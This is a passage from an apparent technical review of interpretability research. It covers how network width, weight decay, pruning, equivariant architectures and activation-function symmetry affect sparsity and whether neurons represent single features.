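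In a smaller test modelled on Frankle and Carbin's, Edelman and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons to learn a parity of five inputs out of 50. They then kept the five neurons with the largest weights, returned them to their starting values and retrained them. These neurons quickly performed well again, whereas most random sets of five did not, so the neurons that mattered after training had started with favourable values.

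These experiments are good evidence that width helps networks find sparse features with less data, but weaker evidence about whether the finished network is sparse. The networks started sparse, but training could change every weight, and the main runs measured how often the network predicted well without counting the weights it used. The parity runs also used weight decay, so they do not isolate the effect of width on sparsity.

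### The sparse subnetwork that takes over during grokking

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, counted the neurons that a wide network uses. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on a parity of three inputs out of 40, using 1,000 examples and weight decay. The networks grokked, going from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples long after they had fitted the training examples.

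At each stage of training, Merrill and colleagues removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights until removing another would have changed a prediction. The number of neurons left fell by orders of magnitude just as the networks began to generalise. In five runs, the final counts were 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8. The neurons that took over had been largely inactive while the network was memorising. Their weights then grew quickly, while those of the other neurons shrank.

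Judging by the final neuron counts, the networks may have learned a solution that people could follow. Three switches have eight possible settings, so eight neurons could each detect one setting. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six neurons. They infer from the counts that the networks use something similar, but matching a count is weaker evidence than tracing the connections. Training did not find a solution with only four neurons, although one exists.

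Merrill and colleagues attribute the sparsity to the weight penalty, which has more influence once the network fits the training data almost perfectly. This agrees with the earlier argument about balanced factors, since weight decay on the weights into and out of a ReLU neuron can act as a penalty on the whole neuron. They also suggest that surplus neurons make the takeover possible by letting a memorising group and a generalising group exist side by side. But all their parity networks had the same width, so the experiment can't show whether a wider network would end with a different number of neurons. The parity task also has a known six-neuron solution, and recognising photographs may have no comparably small one.

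### Wider image classifiers use more weights

Schoots and colleagues varied the width directly to see whether networks follow something like Parkinson's law, by which work expands to fill the time available. Any solution that fits in a narrow network also fits in a wider one, so in principle the wider network could use the same weights and leave the rest unused.

They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, and convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10. After training, they removed the smallest 2% of the weights in each layer, then the next 2%, and so on, until validation accuracy had dropped by 5%. They called the share of weights remaining at that point the effective density. If the task needed a fixed number of weights, this share would halve whenever the number of weights in the network doubled.

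The table shows the results for the fully connected networks. The last column multiplies the total number of weights by the observed share.

| Width relative to standard | Total weights | Share needed | Share expected if the number needed stayed fixed | Approximate number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 70.6% | 100% | 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 50.7% | 91.0% | 64,000 |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 115,000 |
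| 2 | 592,400 | 39.0% | 19.5% | 231,000 |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 6.0% | 622,000 |

The widest network still needed about 622,000 weights after pruning, more than the network of twice the standard width had before pruning. Schoots and colleagues describe the prunable share as largely independent of size. That fits the ResNets, whose density stayed between 53% and 55% over a twentyfold range of widths, better than the fully connected networks, whose prunable share rose from about 29% to 68% over a fiftyfold range. Even so, the number of weights the fully connected networks needed grew about 37-fold.

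One of three explanations Schoots and colleagues consider is that weights that start small stay small, so the starting distribution fixes the density. They tested this by comparing the smallest 40% of weights before and after training. The overlap was about 59% in the convolutional layers of networks trained with Adam, which supports the explanation, but only 3% to 5% in the first two layers of the widest fully connected networks, which counts against it. They compare these figures with a chance level of 16%. That baseline looks wrong because it measures the overlap as a share of all the weights, which couldn't exceed 40%, yet they report 59%. Both conclusions probably stand, because the convolutional layers are above any sensible baseline and the wide fully connected layers are below it.

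Wide networks may also need more weights because they learn different functions from narrow ones. To check, Schoots and colleagues compared which validation images each network classified correctly. The largest fully connected networks resembled one another and differed from the smallest, but the convolutional networks showed no clear pattern by size. The test is crude because two networks can classify the same images correctly in different ways.

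The explanation that matters most for interpretability is that the extra weights in a wide network let different neurons specialise in different tasks. If so, a network could become easier to interpret even as it becomes denser in absolute terms. Schoots and colleagues did not test this, but they cite a 2022 study by Park, which found that doubling the width of a small MNIST network made its neurons more selective for one digit when the optimiser was Adam or Adagrad. The results were mixed with SGD, the optimiser used for the fully connected networks in the table.

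The experiment measures how many weights the trained solution relies on, not the size of the smallest network that could do the task, because Schoots and colleagues did not retrain after pruning, and removing the smallest weights first is not always the best choice. Several copies of one neuron would also make a network look denser than the function it computes. Most importantly, they used no weight decay, so their results count against the idea that width alone makes training favour sparse solutions, but don't contradict the earlier results on penalties. They report that a separate pruning study of OPT language models, with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, found densities consistent with theirs.

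### Pruning misses very sparse networks

A wide network might still be a good starting point for pruning, since it contains more possible sparse subnetworks. Zhang and Papyan (2024), in *Sparsest Models Elude Pruning*, tested this on a problem small enough for a systematic search. The network receives the two coordinates of a point and classifies it by which arm of an angular spiral it belongs to. They compared nine pruning methods in 485,838 experiments.

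Their search first tried different numbers of neurons in each layer and kept the smallest layer sizes that reached a target accuracy. It then tried different ways to connect those neurons, skipping patterns that differed only by swapping neurons. The search found one network with 30 non-zero parameters and 96.0% accuracy, and another with 45 and 99.6%. The best pruning methods needed 44 parameters to exceed 95% accuracy and 61 to exceed 99.5%.

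Most pruning methods did better with three neurons per layer than with many, and at 256 neurons per layer all of them largely failed. One reason is that pruning individual weights can leave a neuron with only inputs or only outputs, so its remaining weights contribute nothing to the classification. A rough calculation shows why this happens more in wide networks. If 45 weights survive at random in a network with 16 neurons per layer, about 2.6 of them on average connect to the two input coordinates. With 256 neurons per layer, the average is 0.17, so most such networks would have no connection to the input. Real pruning methods are more selective than this, but Zhang and Papyan prove that methods starting from a random pattern of connections, such as RigL, produce more disconnected paths as width grows.

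Even with the layer widths from the search, only two pruned networks in 18,954 experiments matched or beat the search's results. Good starting values didn't help the pruning methods much, but they did help the search. When Zhang and Papyan repeated the search from the starting values of the 45-parameter network, they found a network with 38 parameters and 99.7% accuracy.

That improvement also shows that the original 45-parameter network was not the sparsest possible. For the higher accuracy target, the search had covered only 63,208 of about 266 million connection patterns, so the results prove that sparser networks exist than pruning found, but they don't establish the minimum. They also show that having more sparse subnetworks to choose from is of little use if the method can't find them. Zhang and Papyan expect this problem to be worse in larger models, but they could only test small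 ones. None of their nine methods used weight factorisation, so the results don't show whether Kolb and colleagues' approach would have the same difficulty.

### Why a shortage of neurons could mix concepts

Even if wide networks use more weights, each neuron might represent fewer features. The usual argument is based on superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. If a layer with 100 neurons represents 200 features, some of their directions have to overlap, so reading one feature also picks up part of the others, an error called interference. With enough neurons, every feature could have a direction that doesn't overlap with the others, and these directions could line up with individual neurons.

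Widening a layer should reduce interference even before it has room for every feature. The squared overlap between two random directions in a layer of width $m$ averages $1/m$, so going from 100 neurons to 1,000 reduces the average from 1% to 0.1%.

Nobody knows how many features a real network would represent if it had enough neurons. Shi and colleagues describe toy models by Elhage and colleagues (2022) in which training gave some features a dimension each, put others in shared directions and left the rest out. Adding neurons to such a model could let it represent features that the narrower version left out, instead of separating those that share directions. The layer would then represent more features, with about as much sharing as before.

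Whether features share dimensions can depend on how rare they are, as well as on the number of neurons. Shi and colleagues discuss a model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) in which sharing can be optimal if a feature's kurtosis is above 3. For a feature that equals $+a$ or $-a$ equally often when present and zero otherwise, the kurtosis is $1/p$, where $p$ is the fraction of inputs on which it appears. A feature present on half of the inputs has a kurtosis of 2, so in this model it gets either a full dimension or none. One present on 1% has a kurtosis of 100 and may get part of a dimension, depending on its importance.

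In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger found that adding neurons made their toy models more monosemantic but required more computation. They could also make a model more monosemantic without adding neurons or increasing its loss, by guiding training towards solutions with moderately negative biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron inactive unless its input is strong enough, which can stop weak signals from unrelated features from activating it. Some of the mixing of features in these models therefore came from the solution that training happened to reach rather than from a shortage of neurons.

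### Spreading the same weights over more neurons

Widening a network normally adds weights as well as neurons, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helps. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) separate them in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* by keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. They train a network until it has nearly converged, then split each neuron into two or more, giving each new neuron a different part of the original's inputs. After pruning a few weights to keep the total the same, they continue training. For comparison, they train an unsplit network for the same total time.

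The main test used logical formulas whose correct features are known. One formula had 32 inputs in eight groups of four, called clauses, and was true when every input in at least one clause was true. A network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when the inputs of each clause stayed together, and to 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random.

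Random splitting can help because it often separates clauses. If each neuron keeps a random half of its inputs, the chance that it keeps all eight inputs of two particular clauses falls by a factor of about 256. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number that keep all eight falls by a factor of about 128. But random splitting can also divide the inputs of a single clause. With eight original neurons, about 43% of clauses would have no new neuron that receives all four of their inputs, which may be why random splitting helped less.

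Kong and colleagues did not measure accuracy alone. They also calculated the capacity given to each feature,

$$C_i=\frac{(w_i\cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $w_i$ contains the weights from feature $i$ to all the neurons. A feature at right angles to every other feature scores 1. If two features have exactly the same weights and overlap with no others, each scores 1/2. Splitting increased total capacity and, in all but one setting, made the neurons' weight vectors less similar to one another. The improvements in these measures closely tracked the improvements in accuracy as the number of neurons varied.

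However, both measures can miss polysemantic neurons. They give perfect scores to the two rotated features in the earlier example, although both neurons respond to both features. The individual weights are better evidence. Kong and colleagues looked for neurons with a negative bias and positive weights from all four inputs of a clause, a combination that makes the neuron active only when the whole clause is true. They saw this pattern clearly for four of the eight clauses in the unsplit network and for all eight after splitting by clause.

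The case for interpretability is weaker on images. Splitting improved accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet, and made neurons' weights less similar on CIFAR-100. Neither result shows whether a person could identify what a neuron responds to. Dividing the inputs by apparent feature groups worked no better than dividing them at random. Kong and colleagues take this as a sign that their grouping method had not found the true features.

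The gains were largest when the original network had few neurons, and shrank as it became wider. They shrank much less when the number of image classes grew along with the width, which supports the view that the gains depend on the ratio of features to neurons. But Kong and colleagues stress that adding neurons is not enough. A comparison network with the same numbers of neurons and non-zero weights, but with overlapping inputs, generally did worse. The method imposes the sparse connections that help to separate the features, so the results don't show that widening an ordinary dense network would do the same.

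### Features that share a neuron by chance

Neurons can be polysemantic even when a model has at least as many neurons as features. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) studied this problem, called incidental polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues explain that random starting values can link several features to the same neuron, and a sparsity penalty or noise can then preserve those links. Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified models and also observed it in trained ones.

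A simple calculation shows how common such collisions could be. Suppose each of $n$ features settles on one of $m$ neurons at random. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, and each pair shares a neuron with probability $1/m$, so the expected number of shared pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the expected number of pairs sharing a neuron is 4,950 divided by 1,000, or about five. Roughly nine of the 100 features would share a neuron with another feature, even though at least 900 neurons would be empty. Reducing the expected number of shared pairs to one takes about 5,000 neurons. With 5,000 neurons, about 63% of networks would still have at least one shared neuron, and getting that below 5% would take nearly 100,000 neurons.

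Extra width therefore helps, but slowly. To keep the expected number of feature pairs sharing a neuron at one, the number of neurons must grow with the square of the number of features, so 1,000 features would need about 500,000 neurons. If the number of neurons grows only in proportion to the number of features, the fraction of features that share a neuron stays about the same. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions for a particular network, because training may not place features independently or with equal probability.

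The sparsity penalty complicates the larger claim that sparsity leads to interpretability. An L1 penalty is lower when a feature uses one neuron than when it spreads equally strong connections over several. But the penalty is the same whether that neuron is unused or already represents something else. It can therefore produce many zero weights and still leave two unrelated features on one neuron.

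### Evidence from trained language models

Recent measurements in language models confirm that neurons often respond to more than one category, but they provide little evidence about the effect of width. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) calls a neuron polysemantic if it is among the most active 30% for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the sets of most active neurons for positive and negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset shared more than 60% of their members. Two random sets of that size would share about 30%. However, the two classes are closely related, so a neuron that responds to any discussion of films could count as polysemantic.

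Another problem is that one word can have several meanings. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" would be active in texts about money and in texts about rivers, so a measure based on concepts might count two concepts even though the neuron detects one word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies this as a confound in existing measures and tests for it in individual neurons of language models. Some apparent mixing of concepts may therefore come from the choice of categories, so adding neurons wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

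Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, compared models of different widths. In a toy model with strong superposition, the loss fell in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the width, matching the expected fall in overlap between features. The loss of openly available language models fell at a similar rate, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 instead of 1, which is consistent with wider models having less interference. But Liu and colleagues treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature and examined only the layer that predicts the next token. Their results do not show what individual neurons respond to, and neurons could still mix several concepts even if features interfere less. Gao and colleagues varied the size of transformers with sparse weights, but their results depend on forcing weights to zero as well as on adding neurons.

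## The case for building the symmetries of the data into the architecture

Building a symmetry of the data into a network reduces the number of independent weights to train, but it doesn't usually set any weights to zero. The weight matrices become sparse only in a basis that suits the symmetry. That basis has helped researchers explain some small networks completely, but nobody seems to have tested whether equivariant networks in general are easier to understand than ordinary ones.

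### What the constraint does to a layer

Suppose four sensors stand in a ring, and a linear layer turns their four readings into four outputs, one for each sensor. An ordinary layer has 16 free weights. Equivariance requires that if every reading moves one place round the ring, every output does the same. The weight from sensor 1 to output 2 must then equal the weight from sensor 2 to output 3, from sensor 3 to output 4, and from sensor 4 to output 1. The same applies to every other distance round the ring, so only four free weights remain, and each appears four times:

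$$W=\begin{pmatrix} a&d&c&b\\ b&a&d&c\\ c&b&a&d\\ d&c&b&a\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $a=4$, $b=3$, $c=2$ and $d=1$, none of the matrix's 16 entries is zero, so it has a weight sparsity of 0% and a compression ratio of 1, although four numbers describe it completely.

The zeros appear if we describe the readings as a mixture of wave patterns. The layer multiplies the constant pattern $(1,1,1,1)$ by 10 and the alternating pattern $(1,-1,1,-1)$ by 2. It mixes the other two patterns, $(1,0,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,-1)$, only with each other. In this basis six of the 16 entries are non-zero. Complex numbers separate the last two patterns as well, by combining them into $(1,i,-1,-i)$ and $(1,-i,-1,i)$. This is the Fourier basis, in which the same layer is the diagonal matrix

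$$\operatorname{diag}(10,\;2,\;2-2i,\;2+2i).$$

Building in symmetry removes more parameters as the input gets larger. *Equivariant Neural Networks and Piecewise Linear Representation Theory* (Gibson, Tubbenhauer and Williamson, 2024) considers square images whose opposite edges join. For a 10-by-10 image, a general linear layer with an output of the same size has 10,000 weights, and a shift-equivariant one has 100. If the input is an unordered set of points, with one number for each, an equivariant layer has only two free weights, however many points there are. One multiplies a point's own value, and the other multiplies the value of every other point.

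Convolutional networks have many zeros in these matrices because each output depends on only a small neighbourhood. A filter that averages a pixel's four neighbours, for example, uses four of the 100 weights and sets the other 96 to zero. This locality is a separate design choice from shift equivariance, which alone would allow a filter as large as the image.

Engineers have also used symmetry just to save parameters. Hu, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2018), in *Exploring Weight Symmetry in Deep Neural Networks*, made some weight matrices symmetric, so that the weight from channel $i$ to channel $j$ equals the weight from $j$ to $i$. This constraint differs from equivariance, but it also shares weights without removing them. It reduced a ResNet-101 from 44.7 to 34.0 million parameters, while the error on ImageNet rose only from 22.1% to 22.4%. The error of the much smaller MobileNet rose more,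 from 28.2% to 30.6%. Hu and colleagues concluded that the constraint harms overparameterised networks least.

### Why the right basis gives zeros

The ring is one case of a general result called Schur's lemma, which needs three definitions. A group is a set of transformations in which doing any two in turn gives a member of the set, and one in the set undoes each transformation. The four shifts of the ring form a group. A representation assigns a matrix to each transformation, so that the product of two matrices is the matrix for doing the two transformations in turn. (In machine learning, "representation" instead means what a layer encodes.) A representation is simple if the space it acts on has no smaller subspace, apart from zero, that every matrix maps into itself.

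On the ring, a shift leaves the constant pattern unchanged and reverses the signs of the alternating pattern, so each spans a simple representation by itself. A shift turns $(1,0,-1,0)$ into $(0,1,0,-1)$, and another shift turns that into $(-1,0,1,0)$. A shift doesn't turn either of these two patterns into a multiple of itself, so together they span one simple representation with two dimensions.

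By Schur's lemma, an equivariant linear map from one simple representation to another is either zero or invertible. The inputs that the map sends to zero form a subspace, and the transformations keep every vector in that subspace inside it. A simple representation has no such subspace except zero and the whole space, so the map sends either every input to zero or only the zero vector. Similar reasoning shows that its outputs are either all zero or fill the second representation. A non-zero map can therefore only connect two representations that transform in the same way, which is why the layer's matrix has zeros in the new basis. For example, the layer can't turn a constant pattern into an alternating one, because shifting by one position leaves the first unchanged and flips the sign of the second.

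Layers with more channels can have more non-zero entries, because the lemma doesn't restrict mixing between copies of the same simple representation. With 64 channels at each of the four sensors, the matrix has 65,536 entries. In the Fourier basis, up to 16,384 of them can be non-zero, in four blocks of 64 by 64. Training can mix the 64 channels within each block in any way, so the symmetry doesn't help identify what a particular channel stands for.

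### How ReLU mixes the patterns

Schur's lemma covers only linear maps, and a network also needs an activation function. ReLU is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of straight segments. It acts on each sensor separately, so it respects the shifts, but it mixes the wave patterns. For example, it turns $(1,0,-1,0)$ into

$$(1,0,0,0)=\tfrac14(1,1,1,1)+\tfrac14(1,-1,1,-1)+\tfrac12(1,0,-1,0).$$

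The mixing goes only one way. ReLU turns the alternating pattern into $(1,0,1,0)$, which is half constant and half alternating, and keeps a constant pattern constant. Neither result contains any of $(1,0,-1,0)$.

Gibson and colleagues decompose every layer of an equivariant network into simple representations and work out which can influence which. They prove that a non-zero equivariant piecewise linear map from one simple representation to another exists exactly when every transformation that leaves the first unchanged also leaves the second unchanged. The condition is necessary because a transformation that doesn't change the input of an equivariant map can't change its output. For example, moving the ring by two places leaves the alternating pattern unchanged but flips the sign of $(1,0,-1,0)$, so an equivariant map can't turn the alternating pattern into $(1,0,-1,0)$.

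They compare the effect to a guitar string, which produces higher overtones along with the plucked note. In their account, influence passes from lower frequencies to higher ones, so most of a network's complexity lies at high frequencies. Someone who wants to learn a low-frequency function can therefore ignore a large part of the network.

How much the decomposition simplifies a network depends on the group. A ring of eight sensors has five simple representations and 20 possible ways for one to influence another. ReLU produces nine of these, all in one direction. With seven sensors, it produces nine of 12, and all the non-constant representations influence one another in both directions. The difference arises because seven is prime and eight is not.

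These results also consider each simple representation separately, but real activations usually contain several at once, and applying ReLU to a sum is different from applying it to each part and adding the results. For example, with six sensors, ReLU turns the sum of the alternating pattern and $(1,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,1,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, which repeats every three places, into $(2,0,\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12,0)$. This output contains a wave that repeats only every six places, which ReLU could not produce from either pattern alone. A chart of the separate influences could therefore leave out much of what a layer does.

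Gibson and colleagues only "hope" that the new basis will help people interpret equivariant networks. They work through small symmetry groups by hand and by computer, but do not analyse a trained network.

### The missing comparison

A direct test would be to train an equivariant network and an ordinary one to similar accuracy on the same task, then compare how well people could explain or predict what each does. No such experiment seems to have been published.

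The nearest work addresses other questions. *Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models* (Colombini, Bonchi and colleagues, 2025) defines an equivariant operator's interpretability by a measure of complexity that each user can choose. This makes the comparison easier to state, but the answer might depend on the measure chosen. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) measures whether explanation methods respect a model's symmetries, for instance whether the explanation of a shifted image shifts with it, but an explanation that passes this test could still be impossible to follow.

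### Building the symmetry into a sparse autoencoder

The best experimental evidence comes from adding symmetry to the tool for analysing a network instead of to the network itself. The same object at four angles can produce four different activations, so an ordinary sparse autoencoder may need four features for one concept. The version in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) learns one set of features for all the angles, and a separate matrix $M$ that predicts how the activations change when the image turns by 90 degrees. Applying $M$ twice predicts the effect of a half turn. Symmetries that include flips need a second matrix.

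On images of simple shapes, this simple model of the changes explained at least 97% of the variance in the turned or flipped activations of three networks. On galaxy photographs it explained 94% to 95%, compared with 91% to 92% for assuming that the activations don't change. On images of blood cells it explained 88% to 89%, compared with 78% to 81% for assuming no change.

Erdogan and Lucic tested whether the features were useful by training small classifiers, called probes, to answer questions about the images using those features. Each shape image contained four shapes, one in each quarter, and the probes answered 180 yes-or-no questions about which shapes were present, where they were and which way they faced. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed positives and false positives. It compares the best ordinary autoencoder with the best equivariant one,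 for rotations only and with eight features active at a time.

| Question about a shape | Ordinary, 1 feature | Equivariant, 1 feature | Ordinary, 16 features | Equivariant, 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it present? | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| In a given orientation? | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| In a given position? | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| In a given position and orientation? | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

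The best equivariant version won 79 of 80 comparisons, which covered both settings for the number of active features, five limits on the features available to the probe, and symmetries with and without flips.

The gains on orientation may overstate the benefit. Rebuilding the activations of a turned image means applying $M$ the right number of times, which requires knowing the angle, information the ordinary autoencoders don't receive. Detecting whether a shape is present is a fairer test because the answer doesn't depend on the angle, and the gain there is only 0.11 with one feature and 0.04 with 16. For the galaxies and blood cells, the probes used the features without the rebuilding step, and the equivariant versions still did best.

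The better features often came with worse reconstructions of the original activations, as in a toy model with known features, in a pretrained image transformer, and on the galaxies and blood cells. But in two small networks that Erdogan and Lucic trained, the equivariant versions tended to reconstruct better. In the toy model, the equivariant versions recovered the known features more accurately, especially when there were more features than dimensions. Erdogan and Lucic suggest that ordinary autoencoders can reconstruct well by "cheating", using features that match nothing real but help rebuild many different inputs.

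A classifier can use features that a person couldn't name, so good probing scores don't prove that people understand the features. Probes on the network's raw activations often did better than probes on the autoencoders. None of the networks had rotation symmetry built in, so the results support using known symmetries to analyse ordinary networks, but provide little evidence about whether to design networks around them.

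### Networks that learn Fourier patterns by themselves

Ordinary networks can find a basis that suits a symmetry even when the architecture doesn't impose one. The best-known example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 23 hours, $20+5=2$. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers solve such problems by treating numbers as angles on a circle and adding the angles.

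He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give a complete account for an ordinary two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons. After training with 23 numbers, each neuron's weights follow a cosine:

$$\theta[j]=\alpha\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k j}{23}+\phi\right),\qquad \xi[j]=\beta\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k j}{23}+2\phi\right).$$

Here $\theta[j]$ is the weight from the number $j$ to the neuron, and $\xi[j]$ is the weight from the neuron to the answer $j$. Each neuron has one frequency $k$, and together the neurons cover all 11 possible frequencies. A cosine like this is rarely zero at any of the 23 numbers, so the neuron looks dense if we count zero weights, but in the Fourier basis two coefficients describe all 23 of its input weights.

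The output phase is twice the input phase because of how the network adds. This is easiest to calculate with an activation that squares its input, which He and colleagues use for their theory. Squaring the sum of a wave in $x$ and a wave in $y$ produces a wave in $x+y$ with phase $2\phi$, along with unwanted terms. If the neurons for one frequency have evenly spread phases, most of the unwanted terms cancel. Adding the 11 frequencies then gives a high peak at the correct answer and two peaks half as high at $2x$ and $2y$. For $3+5$, the network's output would be highest at 8, with smaller peaks at 6 and 10. Someone who knows the mechanism can therefore predict which wrong answers come closest.

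This network has about 47 neurons for each frequency, and the cancellation depends on having several with different phases. The extra neurons make the sum more accurate, but they don't make the network sparse.

Training leaves each neuron with one frequency, because the frequency that starts with the largest size and the best-aligned phases grows fastest and displaces the others. If the network trains on only some of the possible sums, it memorises them first, and weight decay later removes the traces of other frequencies. Weight decay therefore helps produce sparsity here too, but in the Fourier basis instead of among the weights themselves.

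*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same concentration on single frequencies in a more general form of modular addition. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that the frequencies appear one after another during training, and cites earlier work that found similar features in pretrained language models doing arithmetic.

However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a single ReLU neuron trained without weight decay need not settle on one frequency. This is consistent with the results for 512 neurons, since He and colleagues say that their patterns require a wide enough network. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network's ability to solve the task with Fourier features doesn't explain why training finds them, and treats that question as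 open.

*Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025) studies encoders that become approximately equivariant by training on transformed data, without a hard constraint. It proves that their internal space almost surely contains the regular representation, which includes every simple representation of the group. So a network can contain the components that Schur's lemma separates even if its designer didn't build in the symmetry.

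Finding symmetric patterns in a network's activations doesn't always mean that the network learned them. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) varied the hue of objects around the whole colour circle and recorded how the activations of pretrained image networks changed. The two lowest frequencies accounted for 84% to 88% of the variation. But in one comparison the pattern was stronger in an untrained network than in a trained one (0.976 against 0.868). Much of the pattern therefore came from the images and the architecture.

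## Whether symmetry exposes or hides readable units

Rotation symmetry hides readable units because it lets a network spread each concept over several neurons without changing its output. Individual neurons become natural units only if something breaks this symmetry, as most activation functions do. Researchers can sometimes recover these readable units by choosing new axes for the activations, but a method designed to do this gave weak results on language models.

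### How a rotation mixes the neurons

Suppose a linear layer has two neurons that each copy one feature of the input, so $h_1=x_1$ and $h_2=x_2$. The next layer outputs $2h_1$ and $4h_2$. The two weight matrices are

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

If we rotate the activations by 45 degrees and reverse the rotation in the next layer, the matrices become

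$$W'=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad V'=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\-4&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first neuron now computes the difference between the two features, divided by 1.41, and the second computes their sum, also divided by 1.41. For the input $(1,0)$, the activations change from $(1,0)$ to $(0.71,0.71)$, but the output is still $(2,0)$. The output is also unchanged for every other input, since $V'W'=VW$.

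The data loss therefore can't favour the version with single-feature neurons. Weight decay can't either, because the squared weights add up to 22 in both versions. Four of the eight weights were zero before the rotation, and none are zero after it. Rotating by any other angle would also preserve the output, so there are infinitely many equally good versions, and almost all of them mix the features.

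Rotation symmetry can produce low-rank matrices, as Ziyin showed, but the rank gives only the number of directions a layer uses. To read the layer, a person needs to know which directions they are. This is a serious objection to the idea that symmetry makes networks readable.

### How an activation function makes neurons special

Applying ReLU between the two layers breaks the rotation symmetry. For the input $(0,1)$, the rotated activations are $(-0.71,0.71)$. ReLU turns these into $(0,0.71)$, so the output is $(1,2)$ instead of $(0,4)$. Because the rotation now changes the function, the two versions can have different training losses.

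ReLU still allows permutation and rescaling, but these only reorder the neurons or change the scale of their activations. The neurons therefore form a privileged basis, meaning that training can treat their directions differently from other directions. This doesn't guarantee that each neuron represents one concept, since superposition and chance collisions both occur in networks with ReLU.

Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested whether training responds to this difference. He compared ordinary tanh, which acts on each neuron separately, with a version that treats all directions alike:

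$$f(x)=\tanh(\|x\|)\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

This isotropic tanh shortens the activation vector without changing its direction. It matches ordinary tanh along the neurons' axes, where both shrink a vector of length 1.41 to 0.89. Halfway between two axes, isotropic tanh still shrinks a vector of that length to 0.89, but ordinary tanh shrinks it only to 1.08. Rotating a vector before applying isotropic tanh gives the same result as rotating it afterwards, so the function preserves the rotation symmetry of a linear layer. Ordinary tanh preserves only the symmetry under permutations and sign flips.

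Bird trained autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it, on the CIFAR photographs, with five networks for each activation function. He studied a layer of 18 neurons with no activation function before it, so the limits of tanh could not shape its activations directly. For each of the 153 pairs of neurons, he took the activation vectors with more than three-quarters of their length in that pair's plane, and he combined all the planes in one density plot.

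With ordinary tanh, the activations gathered during training into narrow beams, some along the neurons' axes and others diagonally between them. The activations stayed spread out with isotropic tanh. The typical number of points that met the threshold rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 with ordinary tanh, but stayed near 2,000 with isotropic tanh. That rise overstates the number of images involved, because a vector along one neuron's axis appears in all 17 planes that contain the axis.

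A deeper autoencoder also formed some clusters with isotropic tanh, but they did not line up with the neurons, and Bird attributes them to the data. He found a similar contrast between ordinary Leaky-ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, and an isotropic version. Leaky-ReLU has no upper limit and differs from tanh in most other ways, so the similar result makes symmetry a more likely explanation for the beams.

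### Moving the special directions

Another of Bird's experiments, in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), changes the special directions instead of removing them. Bird rotates a cone through each plane that contains two special directions and records the fraction of activation vectors inside the cone. This fraction rises and falls as the cone turns if the activations cluster around the special directions, and stays constant if they spread evenly.

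The main example is an autoencoder with 24 neurons, trained on MNIST. Bird applied tanh along a non-standard basis of 48 chosen directions, then measured the fraction of test images whose activations fell within a cone reaching about 26 degrees from its centre. After training, this fraction peaked when the cone pointed along the chosen directions. It varied by around 90 percentage points in some planes but barely changed in many others, so the activations used only some of the directions. The activations did not align with the neurons' own axes.

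Together, the two experiments are good causal evidence that neurons are special because the activation function acts on them one at a time. They also count against the simple view that symmetry makes networks readable, since the activation function with more symmetry favoured the use of individual neurons less.

Bird's results are weaker evidence about whether people could read the neurons. A beam halfway between two axes activates both neurons equally, so even a neatly arranged layer can have mixed neurons. Bird found some neurons that matched recognisable categories, but the networks were small and the evidence is mostly density plots. Bird also reports preliminary results that link the beams to worse reconstruction, and warns that someone could use isotropic functions to deliberately make a network hard to audit.

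### Special coordinates in the residual stream

Large transformers often have a few residual-stream coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than the rest, as Tim Dettmers reported. The architecture gives no reason to expect such special coordinates, because every component reads from or writes to the residual stream through a matrix, and those matrices could absorb any rotation of the stream.

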